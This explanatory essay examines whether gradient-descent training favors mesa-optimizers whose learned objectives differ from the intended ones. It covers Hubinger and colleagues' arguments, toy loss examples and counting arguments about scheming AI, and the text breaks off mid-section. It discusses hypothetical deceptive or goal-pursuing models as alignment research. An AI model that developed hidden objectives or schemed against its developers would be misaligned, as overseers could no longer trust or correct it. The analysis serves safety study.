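# Mesa-optimization and whether training is a search over algorithms

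## What training does, and two ways to describe it

Mesa-optimization occurs when a machine-learning process, which is a kind of optimizer, produces a model that is also an optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and argued that advanced training could produce such models, with objectives that no programmer chose. They mostly treat training as a search over algorithms, but gradient descent, the method used to train nearly every modern neural network, makes small changes to the weights of one network. How much of their argument holds if we describe training in the second way?

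### Weights, loss and reward

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Large language models have billions of weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them until the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data, is low. For a model that predicts the next word of a text, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39, and if it was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69.

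Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one step:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of all the weights and L(w) is the loss at those weights. The gradient ∇L(w) is a list of the same length that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The step moves each weight in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry in the gradient, and the learning rate η scales the size of the move. In practice, programmers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step, so the steps are noisy.

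The gradient depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so a far better network elsewhere in the space of weights has no effect on the step unless that slope happens to lead towards it. Training also changes a single network, without comparing it with any others.

Reinforcement learning applies the same idea where there is no correct answer to copy. The network is now a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The policy acts, some reward follows, and the simplest policy-gradient update is

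w ← w + ηR∇log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, and R is the total reward that followed. (The sign is a plus because reward should go up.) Actions that preceded a high reward become more probable. A common refinement subtracts the average reward from R, so that worse-than-usual actions become less probable.

The update depends only on actions that the policy took. Suppose one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and the policy picks the good one once in a thousand tries. Under the simple rule, nothing changes until the policy first takes the good action, which requires a thousand tries on average. If the chance were one in a trillion, training would in practice never find the good action, however large the reward. Textbooks still describe this as search. The chapter *Policy Search*, for example, treats tuning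 a policy's parameters as searching the space of policies.

### Two optimizers and two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues use "base optimizer" for the training process and "base objective" for the criterion by which it evaluates the model. The base objective is the loss in ordinary supervised training and generally the expected total reward in reinforcement learning. Training produces a learned algorithm, which may or may not itself be an optimizer.

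"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its mechanism. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" (of outputs, plans, strategies or the like) for elements that do well by an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Producing a good result is not enough. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for one that held water. An image classifier is generally like the cap. Training has optimized it to make few errors, but it does no optimizing of its own when it labels a picture.

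A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that meets the definition of an optimizer, and the objective it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of one above.) Suppose two networks play chess equally well. The first uses many learned rules of thumb to map features of the position straight to a move. The second plays out several lines internally, scores where each one leads and returns the best. Only the second performs inner search, meaning a computation inside the trained model that evaluates several candidates and returns a good one, so only the second has a mesa-objective. That objective can differ from the base objective the programmers wrote, because nobody wrote it and it is whatever scoring rule happened to produce good play during training.

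The term refers to the whole network when it works in this way, not to a separate agent inside it.

The definition of an optimizer refers to its internal workings, even though its behaviour is what does damage. Hubinger explained why on the podcast AXRP (2021). The aim is to estimate how likely a training process is to end in an optimizer, which is hard to do without knowing what an optimizer looks like. The drawback, as the 2019 paper concedes, is that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists and researchers would struggle to tell whether a given model is one. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, treats search as a matter of degree, with a process being more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before it returns the best. Vendrov counts gradient descent as a central example of search and a thermostat as the central counter-example.

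### Selection and control

Hubinger and colleagues assume that learning algorithms search a space of possible weights, but gradient descent may not be a central example of search. The most useful tool for examining their assumption is a distinction from Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to their work. Demski thought the word "optimizer" covered two different things.

A selection process can build and score many candidates in turn before choosing one. A bad candidate only wastes time, and trying it does not affect how good the later ones are. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, a standard algorithm that moves among possible solutions and gradually becomes less likely to accept a worse one. A control process has only one path, so every step affects the final result. The main example here is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and corrects its course but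 cannot fly back and try another approach. A later essay, *Control vs Selection* (2024), describes a selection counterpart to the missile, a device that teleports its user to any point in space and back as many times as it takes to find the target.

The difference affects how optimization can be measured. A well-known proposal, which Demski credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to measure how small a target the process hits in a space of possibilities. With selection, the analyst can count the possibilities in that space and compare the final choice with a random draw, but with control, the other possibilities are only things that might have happened, so the analyst has to decide which of them to count.

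By these criteria, gradient descent is a mix of selection and control. It resembles selection in that only the final network matters, however badly the earlier ones perform, and Demski classifies it as selection. But gradient descent does not visit a distant candidate and come back, since each network is a slight modification of the one before. Demski considered this point but gave it little weight, because with local search all the options remain available and the algorithm merely "limits itself to considering a smaller list". On this view, the local part is a bit of control inside a search, used to decide what to try next with little computation.

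A machine-learning researcher who commented on the 2019 work, when it first appeared as a series of online posts, said that even standard learning algorithms, as distinct from the models they produce, did not seem like search, though their objectives are clear enough to fit the mesa-optimization account. When pressed on reinforcement learning, the commenter said it depends on the feedback. If rewards are rare, a policy has to try things until something works, which does look like search. If rewards are dense, or someone supplies demonstrations, learning is more like following instructions. This seems right, if incomplete, and it means that whether training looks like search can differ between two runs that use the same update rule.

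The disagreement continued in 2026. Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, listed both gradient descent on Atari games and bacteria developing antibiotic resistance as cases of selection. One reader objected that gradient descent has "no pool of candidates", no rejection and no competition. Another replied that each update can be seen as a competition among all possible small steps, scored by the slope of the loss.

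That reply has some mathematical support, because blind variation with selective retention, done in small enough steps, is gradient descent with noise. If each step adds a small random change δ to the weights, with every direction equally likely, and keeps it with a probability that rises with the improvement it brings, then the changes that are kept point, on average, straight down the gradient. This is because a small δ changes the loss by about δ·∇L(w).

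This equivalence should be used cautiously because it describes gradient descent as selection among the immediate neighbours of the current network. Most of the argument for mesa-optimization concerns selection among whole algorithms, which may lie far apart in the space of weights. A process can always choose the best neighbour and still never come near the best algorithm. This difference also matters for a better-known argument. According to the essay *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their case against gradient-based methods of aligning AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mainly on a comparison with natural selection.

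Demski ends by suggesting that the distinction between selection and control may be more about how we analyze a system than about what kind of system it is. We can analyze a chess program as a controller by asking how it performs in a real game, where it cannot take back a move, or as a selector by looking at how it compares lines of play. We can also analyze training both ways, as long as we keep track of what each analysis assumes.

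### Three descriptions of training

On the search reading, training picks one algorithm out of a space of algorithms by score and simplicity. A literal version of this search would go through all possible programs, starting with the shortest, and return the first that fits the data. This would take far too long for programs of any interesting size. *LLM-ERM* (2025) points out that there are about 10^20 possible programs of up to 20 symbols in an alphabet of 10. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about three thousand years. Deep learning is attractive because it avoids this enumeration.

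The search reading is best taken as a claim about the results of training. Using it requires a list of the algorithms that would score well and a measure of their simplicity. The usual measure is description length, the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour, whatever its running time. The prediction does not depend on the starting weights, the order of the data or the intermediate networks. On this reading, we would expect training to return a compact optimizer if one scores well enough, which is roughly the argument for mesa-optimization.

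On the local reading, training is a series of small adjustments to one network, each of which depends on what the network already does. Predicting the result requires working out what the intermediate networks look like and whether each improves on the last. If an algorithm improves performance only when it is nearly complete, training does not favor its partial versions, which may be a barrier to reaching an optimizer. Training may also be path dependent, so that two runs on the same task end in different algorithms because they started from different weights or used the data in a different order. The local reading is much easier to apply after training than before it, because following the steps in detail comes close to doing the training.

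Hubinger and colleagues use both descriptions. They find it more plausible that training will produce an optimizer if the base optimizer looks for the shortest program that solves the task, but say this is less clear for realistic base optimizers. They also note that almost every training method in use is a form of local search, so training will find a mesa-optimizer only if it performs well and can be reached through small, mostly improving steps. They don't work this caveat into the rest of their argument.

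As-if selection is the middle view. Training changes a network's weights in small local steps, but we can predict its result as though it had been picked from all the networks that score well. Similarly, a marble on a shaken, dented tray only follows the slope where it is, but we can predict that most marbles will end up in the wide dents. For networks, the counterpart of a dent's width is parameter volume, the share of all weight settings that implement a given behaviour.

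In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman says the essay's ideas are widespread among researchers at frontier laboratories. People who liken deep learning to a search for simple programs can hold that gradient descent builds a program piece by piece, rather than enumerating programs, and still tends to arrive at a simple one.

We can use as-if selection to predict how often training will produce each solution. If we train the same architecture a thousand times from different random starts, each solution should appear about as often as it would in random draws from the networks that score well. The local reading is consistent with that outcome but gives no reason to expect it in general.

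### A loss with two valleys

All three descriptions can be tried on a network with a single weight. Let the loss be

L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w

The squared part is zero at w = 1 and w = −1, and the term 0.3w tilts the curve so that the left side is lower. The curve has two valleys, one with its bottom near w = −1.04, where the loss is about −0.31, and the other near w = 0.96, where the loss is about 0.29. (A negative loss is not a problem here, since only differences in loss matter.) The curve rises to a hump between them, near w = 0.08, where the loss is about 1.01.

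A global search, which could be as crude as computing L at every point of a fine grid, returns −1.04.

Suppose gradient descent starts at w = 0.5. The slope of the loss, 4w³ − 4w + 0.3, is −1.2 there, so the loss decreases to the right and the weight moves that way. With a learning rate of 0.1, it goes to 0.62, then 0.74, 0.85 and 0.91, and after eight steps it has settled at 0.96, where the slope is zero. The left valley is 0.6 deeper, but this didn't affect any of the steps. If the run had started at w = 0, on the other side of the hump, it would have ended at −1.04.

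The step size matters too. With a learning rate of 0.6, the weight goes from 0.5 to 1.22 and then over the hump to −0.39. The seventh step takes it past 5, where the slope is so steep that the eighth takes it hundreds of units below zero, and the swings keep growing. Noise from random batches can also carry a run over a hump, usually without such large swings.

Suppose a loss below 0.35 counts as scoring well. The values of w that qualify form a stretch about 0.83 long in the left valley and another about 0.25 long in the right one. A random draw from them lands on the left 77% of the time, so as-if selection predicts that 77% of runs will end there. But if many runs start at points spread evenly between −2 and 2 and descend in very small steps, only 52% end on the left. Where a run ends depends on which side of the hump it starts on, regardless of how wide the valley is near its floor. In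 this example, as-if selection correctly predicts that more runs end on the left than on the right, but it greatly overestimates the proportion. The search reading does worse, since it predicts that every run ends on the left.

These conclusions don't carry over to real networks, which have billions of weights and few isolated minima of this kind. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog essay that compares training with evolution, describes most directions in weight space as neutral, meaning that moving along them barely changes performance. If so, the low-loss region is more like a network of connected valley floors than a pair of pits.

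Adding even one weight can change where gradient descent ends up. Suppose we add a weight v and the loss becomes (w² + v² − 1)² + 0.3w, which equals the old loss when v = 0. The two valleys are now opposite sides of a single ring-shaped valley around the hump. The point at w = 0.96 is no longer a minimum, because the loss decreases as v moves away from zero in either direction. A run that starts at w = 0.5 with v very slightly off zero still approaches that point and slows down there, but then follows the ring around the hump to w = −1.04.

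The example also leaves out algorithms, since each value of w is only a number with a loss attached. In a real network, a vast number of weight settings can compute the same function, and settings that agree on all the training data can behave differently on other inputs. Knowing which valley a run ended in would not be enough to determine whether the network there performs inner search.

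## The argument that training will find learned optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues made a theoretical case for mesa-optimization instead of pointing to examples, because they expected it mainly in systems more advanced than any in 2019. In the second section of their paper, they consider which tasks and training methods would make a learned optimizer more likely.

The idea of mesa-optimization is a few years older than the name. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an online encyclopedia entry, held that a system under enough optimization pressure can turn into an optimizer, as happened when natural selection produced human brains. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the entry to about 2016. Hubinger and colleagues dropped the word "daemon" because of its anthropomorphic connotations and tried to explain when and why training would produce optimizers.

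### A budget of bits

Some tasks give no reason to expect a learned optimizer. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that has learned them gains nothing by searching. But in 2019 the best chess and Go programs combined learned rules of thumb with a hand-coded tree search, which played out many possible continuations. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one.

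"Risks from Learned Optimization" measures optimization in bits, where one bit cuts a set of possibilities in half, so ten bits narrow 1,024 policies to one. It hypothesizes that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning the network in advance, or the network can supply them by searching when it runs. Tuning has to prepare the network for every kind of task it might meet, whereas a search at run time only has to deal with the task at hand.

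Suppose there are N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A learned optimizer that contributes x bits on each task costs f(x) of them to build. The rest go into tuning and spread evenly over the N kinds, so each kind of task receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. The model assumes that training ends at the x that makes this total largest, subject to f(x) being no more than P.

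One more bit of inner search adds a full bit on every task, while the same training effort put into tuning would be split among the N kinds of task. Improving the search is therefore worthwhile until the next bit takes N bits of training, or until no training effort is left.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. If we take P = 1000 and f(x) = x², adding one bit to x uses about 2x bits of P, so the best x is N/2 as long as (N/2)² is at most 1000.

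| Kinds of task (N) | Best x | Bits from tuning | Total | Total with tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1000.25 | 1000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 10 kinds of task, the learned optimizer supplies 5 of the 102.5 bits of optimization, and the network would do nearly as well without it. With 100 kinds, the formula N/2 gives a 50-bit search, but building one would take 2,500 bits and training has only 1,000. Those 1,000 bits can build a search of at most √1000, or about 31.6, bits. Building it leaves nothing for tuning, so the search supplies all the optimization, which is still about three times what tuning alone would achieve.

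As long as f rises with x and does not depend on N, a larger N never lowers the best x. This is the model's main conclusion, and it doesn't require the cost to be x². But the model relies on several other assumptions, and Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable simplifications.

The argument assumes that the N kinds of task share nothing, so a rule of thumb that helps with one is useless for the rest. Real tasks overlap, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that N is vague because an environment can be divided into kinds at several levels.

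The argument also assumes that building the optimizer takes the same amount of optimization power however varied the tasks are. The paper's reason is that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere, though it concedes that the amount won't be completely independent of the environment. Hubinger similarly said on AXRP that the optimization machinery is something you want to build only once. But a search may need separate rules of thumb for each kind of task to finish in reasonable time. In the extreme case where building the optimizer takes N times as much optimization power, so that f(x) = Nx², the best x is half a bit for any N up to 4,000, and the argument for learned optimizers no longer holds.

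In the model, a bit of search is worth exactly as much as a bit of tuning. This holds only if the search aims at whatever the base objective rewards. The model also leaves out the computation needed to run the search, although the paper notes that the available computation limits x. A search that tried candidates one at a time would need to evaluate 32 of them to supply 5 bits, but about three billion to supply 31.6 bits.

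The most important assumption here is that training ends at the best x. With f(x) = x² this is fairly harmless, because the total rises steadily from x = 0 to the best value, so a process that raised x a little at a time would get there too. But suppose the first 500 bits of machinery do nothing by themselves, so that f(x) = 500 + x² for any x above zero. With 100 kinds of task, the best x is now about 22.4, which gives more than double the total from tuning alone. Yet the total falls from 10 to 5 as soon as training has put 500 bits into the machinery, and it doesn't get back to 10 until the search contributes about 5.3 bits. A process that only takes small improving steps would stay at x = 0. The budget model therefore favors learned optimizers on the search reading whatever the shape of f, provided N is large enough, but on the local reading the shape of f can determine whether training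 produces one.

The model also suggests that developers could avoid learned optimizers by keeping N small. Hubinger and colleagues mention that developers could build many narrow AI services instead of one general system. When AXRP host Daniel Filan pressed this idea, Hubinger doubted that it would be enough. He said the world is so varied that even if developers split the work among 10,000 systems, each would still face enough variety to need search.

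### Short programs and long mazes

The second argument starts from a bias towards simplicity, which Hubinger and colleagues expect in almost every training method. If several algorithms score equally well, training should tend to produce a compact one, and a search can be a very compact way to produce complicated behavior. This argument doesn't require the tasks to be varied.

Their example is a network that trains on a single maze and has to output a path through it. The network could store either the route or a method for solving mazes. Suppose the maze has 10,000 forks with two paths at each, and the correct turns follow no pattern. Storing the route then takes 10,000 bits. A program that solves any maze can explore every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit, and then trace the route back. A programmer could write this in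 perhaps 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. If training returned the shortest program that solves the task, it would return the general maze solver, even though it had only used one maze. But if the maze had only 100 forks, the stored route would be much shorter than the solver.

The maze solver performs inner search, since it considers many paths and returns one that reaches the exit. It is short because it contains instructions for finding the route rather than the route itself, but it takes longer to run. On AXRP, Hubinger compared an optimizer with a lookup table that lists the same actions, which is enormous but faster. Filan replied that a table listing everything a dangerous optimizer would do is just as dangerous. Hubinger thought that training was very unlikely to find such a table, because the table would have to list the results of the search even for situations that never came up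 in training.

Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons why training would favor compact algorithms. A network's limited size restricts how much it can store. Programmers often add a penalty on large weights or make different parts of the network share the same weights. And networks seem more likely to fit simple functions than complicated ones even without such a penalty.

In the 2021 interview, Hubinger relied on two further considerations. The first is that neural networks often do well on inputs they have never seen, which they could not do if they only memorized their data. He attributed this to a preference for simple functions and to the world having fairly simple descriptions. The second is double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as training continues past the point where it fits all of its training data. Hubinger interpreted the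 first network to fit the data as just the one training happens to find first, and thought further training selects the simplest of the many that fit. He added that developers rarely train that far, and that very short training also has strong biases, though different ones.

The budget argument and the compression argument differ on how more training affects inner search. In the budget model, extra training eventually goes into tuning. With 100 kinds of task, raising P from 1,000 to 10,000 bits raises the best x from 31.6 to 50, but tuning now supplies 75 bits. At P = 100,000, tuning supplies 975 bits out of 1,025. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues expect that models that take far more computation to train than to run will mostly be networks of well-tuned rules of thumb. But on AXRP, Hubinger said that more training makes mesa-optimizers more likely, because it selects harder for simplicity.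 In the budget argument, inner search is a way to cope with scarce training, whereas in the compression argument it results from abundant training. Both could be right about different systems, but evidence that heavily trained models contain inner searches would support the compression argument much more than the budget argument.

### Predicting people

The third argument is about tasks that involve people. Humans often act as optimizers, so a system that predicts them may need to reason about optimization. Hubinger and colleagues think the system could then reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. This could happen even if the task isn't explicitly to model people, because a model of the people who produced the training data helps to predict the data.

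On AXRP, Hubinger described a language model that generates several possible continuations of a text, evaluates them and returns the best. He considered mesa-optimization less likely in language models than in reinforcement learning, but not unlikely. To avoid it, developers could restrict AI to subjects that don't involve modeling people, such as chemistry and protein folding, although he noted that this would rule out uses such as running a company.

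This argument is weaker than the other two. A system that can represent a person's search has the parts for a search of its own, but training will only use them that way if doing so improves the score. To show that it would, we still need the budget argument, the compression argument or something like them.

### The argument in five premises

Hubinger and colleagues present these considerations as factors that make mesa-optimization more or less likely, and they never set them out as a single argument with numbered premises. The following version is a reconstruction, which makes it easier to test each part under the different descriptions of training:

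1. We can predict the outcome of training from which algorithms score well, together with a bias among them.
2. The bias favors compact algorithms.
3. On hard and varied tasks, the compact algorithms that score well are inner searches.
4. Training can reach these inner searches.
5. Only behavior during training constrains their objectives.

The first four premises imply that training on hard and varied tasks will tend to produce mesa-optimizers. According to the fifth, their objectives may differ from the ones the programmers intended.

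Premise 1 is implicit in how the authors write about training. In the budget model they assume that "the base optimizer will select the value of x" that gives the best result, and in the compression argument they say that it will tend to "look for a highly compressed policy". It is clearest in a pair of equations from the start of their third section:

θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

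Here θ is a setting of the weights, π_θ is the policy that a network with those weights follows, and E is an expected value. In the first equation, training returns the weights θ* whose policy scores highest on the base objective O_base. In the second, that policy is also the one that scores highest on the mesa-objective O_mesa. This assumes that the mesa-optimizer searches perfectly.

Taken literally, the first equation describes a search over every possible setting of the weights. In the example with two valleys, that search would return −1.04 wherever training started, whereas gradient descent does not always reach that value. But premise 1 doesn't require a literal search, since it also holds under as-if selection. Under the local reading, premise 1 is false in general, although it might hold for particular tasks.

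Premise 2 is that "base optimizers are generally biased in favor of selecting learned algorithms with lower complexity." The compression argument needs this premise but the budget argument does not, because there scarce training is enough to make inner search worthwhile. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a small budget rules out policies with long descriptions in much the same way a simplicity bias does. P bits of optimization can pick out one policy from at most 2^P equally likely ones.

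In support of premise 3, Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer "a highly-compressed version of whatever policy it ends up implementing" and say that search tends to generalize well across diverse environments. They limit the claim to certain tasks. Tic-tac-toe is too easy to need a search, and a classifier trained on random noise can't benefit from compression because noise has no structure to exploit. The premise also requires that no other compact algorithm does as well as search, and the maze example doesn't establish this because it compares search only with a stored route. A later essay, *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, predicts an intermediate case in which networks contain a messy stack of rules of thumb with some search-like abilities.

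The authors state premise 4 as a requirement: "there needs to be a path through the space of learned algorithms" that leads to the optimizer, with performance improving along nearly all of it. They don't argue that such a path exists. Their closest claim is that larger and more flexible networks are more likely to yield mesa-optimizers because they can represent more algorithms. This shows that there are more optimizers for training to find, but not that gradient descent can reach any of them.

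Premise 5 rests on the remark that training selects mesa-optimizers "according to the output they produce". The equations show this too, since O_mesa affects the result only through the policy. Two objectives that lead to the same behavior in training therefore get the same score. Unlike premises 2 and 3, this claim about scores also holds on the local reading, because gradient descent also evaluates the network by its outputs. The premise leaves open which objective a network would end up with when several are compatible with its behavior in training.

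### The authors' reservations

Hubinger and colleagues raise several doubts about their own argument. The most general is that it is less clear for realistic training methods than for a search for the shortest program. They say the opposite extreme, a method that learns the output for each input separately, can never produce a learned optimizer. Gradient descent on a large network lies somewhere between these extremes, but they don't say where.

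A second doubt is that local search may not find an optimization algorithm, because a significant part of the algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. In the modified budget model, for example, the first 500 bits of machinery did nothing by themselves. They say that how often training can get past such gaps is likely to be critical.

The third reservation is about running time. A penalty on description length should favor mesa-optimizers, but a penalty on time should work against them, because it favors networks that store their answers over networks that search for them. The maze solver above would need at least 10,000 rounds of exploration. An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, often around a hundred. If each round took one layer, the search would not finish, while a stored route needs no exploration. Hubinger and colleagues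 offer a speculative conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit runs each of its gates once, so limiting its size also limits how much it computes.

Memory would relax this limit. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so it can continue a computation over many steps, and the authors expect such networks to be more favorable to mesa-optimization. A language model that writes out its reasoning has a similar advantage because it can read its own earlier text. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that this could allow fairly complicated reasoning, even though a single pass through the network is too short for many forms of search.

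Natural selection is also an imperfect guide to deep learning because it acts on DNA and shapes the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel and think it favors compact brain designs. Deep learning sets each weight directly, so it lacks this funnel and therefore one source of the bias in premise 2. They suggest that this source of bias might return if developers trained a system to design the architectures of other networks.

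Finally, programmers can build a search into the system themselves, as they did for chess and Go, and this reduces the benefit of learning one. But Hubinger said on AXRP that the built-in search might not be the kind the task requires, in which case a network inside the system could still learn another.

The reservations are serious enough that the paper supports a weaker conclusion than the five premises do. It gives reasons why inner search would be useful and compact, but leaves open whether ordinary training favors the right kind of compactness or can reach a search algorithm in small steps.

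### Hubinger's later statements

In 2021 Hubinger told the AXRP podcast he was fairly sure that search would be a component of future models, but not that they would contain a single coherent optimization process with a coherent objective. He guessed that most models at the time were not mesa-optimizers. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level and seemed to be trying to win. He suspected that it was mainly a collection of rules of thumb that training had selected because they won games.

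Filan also asked in what language optimizers are supposed to be simple, since a short computer program may not correspond to a simple setting of the weights. Hubinger said he didn't know, but guessed that encoding a search in a network is not very hard, particularly if the network has many layers. He had no strong results to support this and thought that researchers lacked good measures of simplicity for neural networks. This matters for the maze example, which measures simplicity by the length of a program.

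In November 2025, Hubinger argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, that training a model only to predict text should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and that this had stayed true as models grew. He put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this kind of training at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. His newer view doesn't contradict his earlier remarks about language models, since a model could search for the most likely next word without pursuing any goal in the world. But it means the human-modeling argument no longer supports much of his concern.

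He worried most about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a business. In early 2024 he had given this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and he described it as the traditional threat that he and his co-authors first wrote about in 2019. He reasoned that a system can do well on such tasks only if it acts as a coherent agent with long-term goals, so enough training on them is likely to create one. He thought developers had not yet done enough of this training to encounter the full problem.

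This version replaces premise 3 with a claim about performance. Agents with long-term goals, compact or not, are supposed to emerge because nothing else scores well on long tasks, so premise 2 matters much less. Premises 1 and 4 matter as much as before, because training still has to get from the starting network to such an agent.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes training partly as a search and partly as a more local process that stays near its starting point. A model in reinforcement learning isn't told what the reward is, so it is "essentially searching blindly through the prior until it finds something that works". The prior is the behavior that the model is already disposed to produce. Hubinger thinks that a small amount of reinforcement learning mostly brings out a character that the model could already imitate. He proposes teaching models about the intended behavior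 beforehand, so that training is more likely to produce it. This proposal assumes that the result depends on where training starts. With enough long-horizon training, he expects the demands of the task to matter more than the starting point.

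## Whether the result of training can be predicted without following its steps

According to Premise 1, scores and a bias among algorithms are together enough to predict the outcome of training. The crudest way to make such a prediction is to count possibilities. If most of the functions that fit the training data have some property, we might expect the trained network to have it too. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, tried this reasoning on a case where the answer is already known.

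### Counting functions

They were responding to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report *Scheming AIs* (2023) used the number of possible goals to argue about how likely training is to produce a deceptive model. They parodied this argument by applying the same reasoning to overfitting. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs outside its training data. The parody concludes that, because more functions overfit than generalize, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

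Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every problem. The training set contains 992 problems. Fitting it fixes 992 answers and leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions, nearly all of them useless at addition. Their software could not compute the fraction that get more than half of the other problems right, but a rough estimate by hand is one in 10^185,000,000. If training picked a fitting function at random, the network would never learn to add, but real networks trained on this set do generalize to new problems. The count also implies that wider networks should generalize worse, because they can express more functions, but in practice they usually generalize better.

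Real networks can represent the bad functions, so we can't save the count by excluding them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks on a "poisoned" loss, which rewarded right answers on the training data and wrong answers on a second set of data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on the same test. *Loss landscape is all you need*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, describes a network with over 10,000 weights that can fit all its training images and misclassify all 10,000 test images.

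The poisoned networks also seem to lie close to the good ones. A t-SNE map of the weights shows the poisoned networks scattered around the path that ordinary training took. t-SNE squeezes many dimensions into two and doesn't preserve distances reliably, so the map shows closeness only roughly. Gradient descent apparently could have ended at one of the poisoned networks but didn't.

### Weighing functions by volume

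Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favor one. Its predictions depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For a die, we could assign equal probability to each of the six faces, or to every orientation it might come to rest in. The second choice predicts that the die will balance on a corner most of the time. They conclude from this that counting arguments have no force.

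Hubinger replied in the comments that one should count weight settings instead of functions. A simple function leaves more of the weights free to take any value, so more settings implement it and its parameter volume is larger.

Suppose a network has 100 weights, each either 0 or 1. One simple behavior that fits the training data requires particular values for 20 weights and works whatever the other 80 are, so 2^80 settings implement it. About a billion (2^30) complicated behaviors fit the data equally well, but each requires particular values for 60 weights. Each therefore has 2^40 settings, which makes 2^70 in all. Although there are a billion complicated behaviors, a random draw from the settings that fit is about a thousand times as likely to give the simple one. If there were 2^50 complicated behaviors instead, the draw would be about a thousand times as likely to give one of them as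 the simple one.

A good reason to apply indifference to weights rather than functions is that programmers draw the starting weights at random. Belrose and Pope mention, but don't accept, the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle only to variables that explain the others. That proposal would also favor weights, since the weights explain the function and not the other way round. But both points concern the network before training. Gradient descent then moves the weights, and the probability that it reaches a given function needn't match the volume of weight space that produces that function.

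We can at least say what a random draw would give. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that picks its weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. No one could run this learner on a problem of any size, and they describe it as the "dumbest possible" learning rule. They prove that if a small network of width w and depth d could have produced the labels, then a randomly chosen network of width W and depth D that fits n examples will usually be wrong on a fraction of new inputs no greater than about

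wdWD/n

up to constants and logarithmic factors. (Width is the number of units in each layer, and depth is the number of layers.) The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, and its weights can usually vary a little without changing the output much. Together these settings take up far more volume than the settings that fit the data and generalize badly.

If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1000 and D = 10, then wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the random learner needs several hundred thousand examples, while a classical guarantee based on the large network's size would need many millions. The learner still generalizes, with a weaker guarantee, if someone corrupts a limited number of the labels and forces it to fit those too.

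The theorem counters the parody by showing that a random choice among weights that fit the data can generalize, even though a random choice among functions that fit the data cannot. But it doesn't apply to gradient descent. It also measures simplicity by network size, and a function can be simple in some sense without occupying much of the volume of weight space. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) points out that random networks tend to compute functions that are insensitive to changes in input, but that some simple functions remain unlikely.

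### Trading fit against complexity

So far every candidate has fitted the data equally well. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with many redundant parameters, covers the case where some fit better than others. Its central formula is

F ≈ nL + λ log n

F is the free energy of a region of weight space. It determines how often Bayesian sampling, which draws weight settings at random but is more likely to draw those that fit the data, ends up in that region. Reducing F by 1 makes the region about 2.7 times as likely. n is the number of training examples, and L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region, so nL is the total loss at that point. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity, and the logarithm is natural.

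The second term comes from volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) explains that the volume of settings whose loss is within c of the region's minimum is roughly proportional to c^λ when c is small. Bayesian sampling multiplies the probability of a setting by e^(−nc) if its loss is c worse per example, so settings with c much above 1/n hardly count. The remaining settings have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

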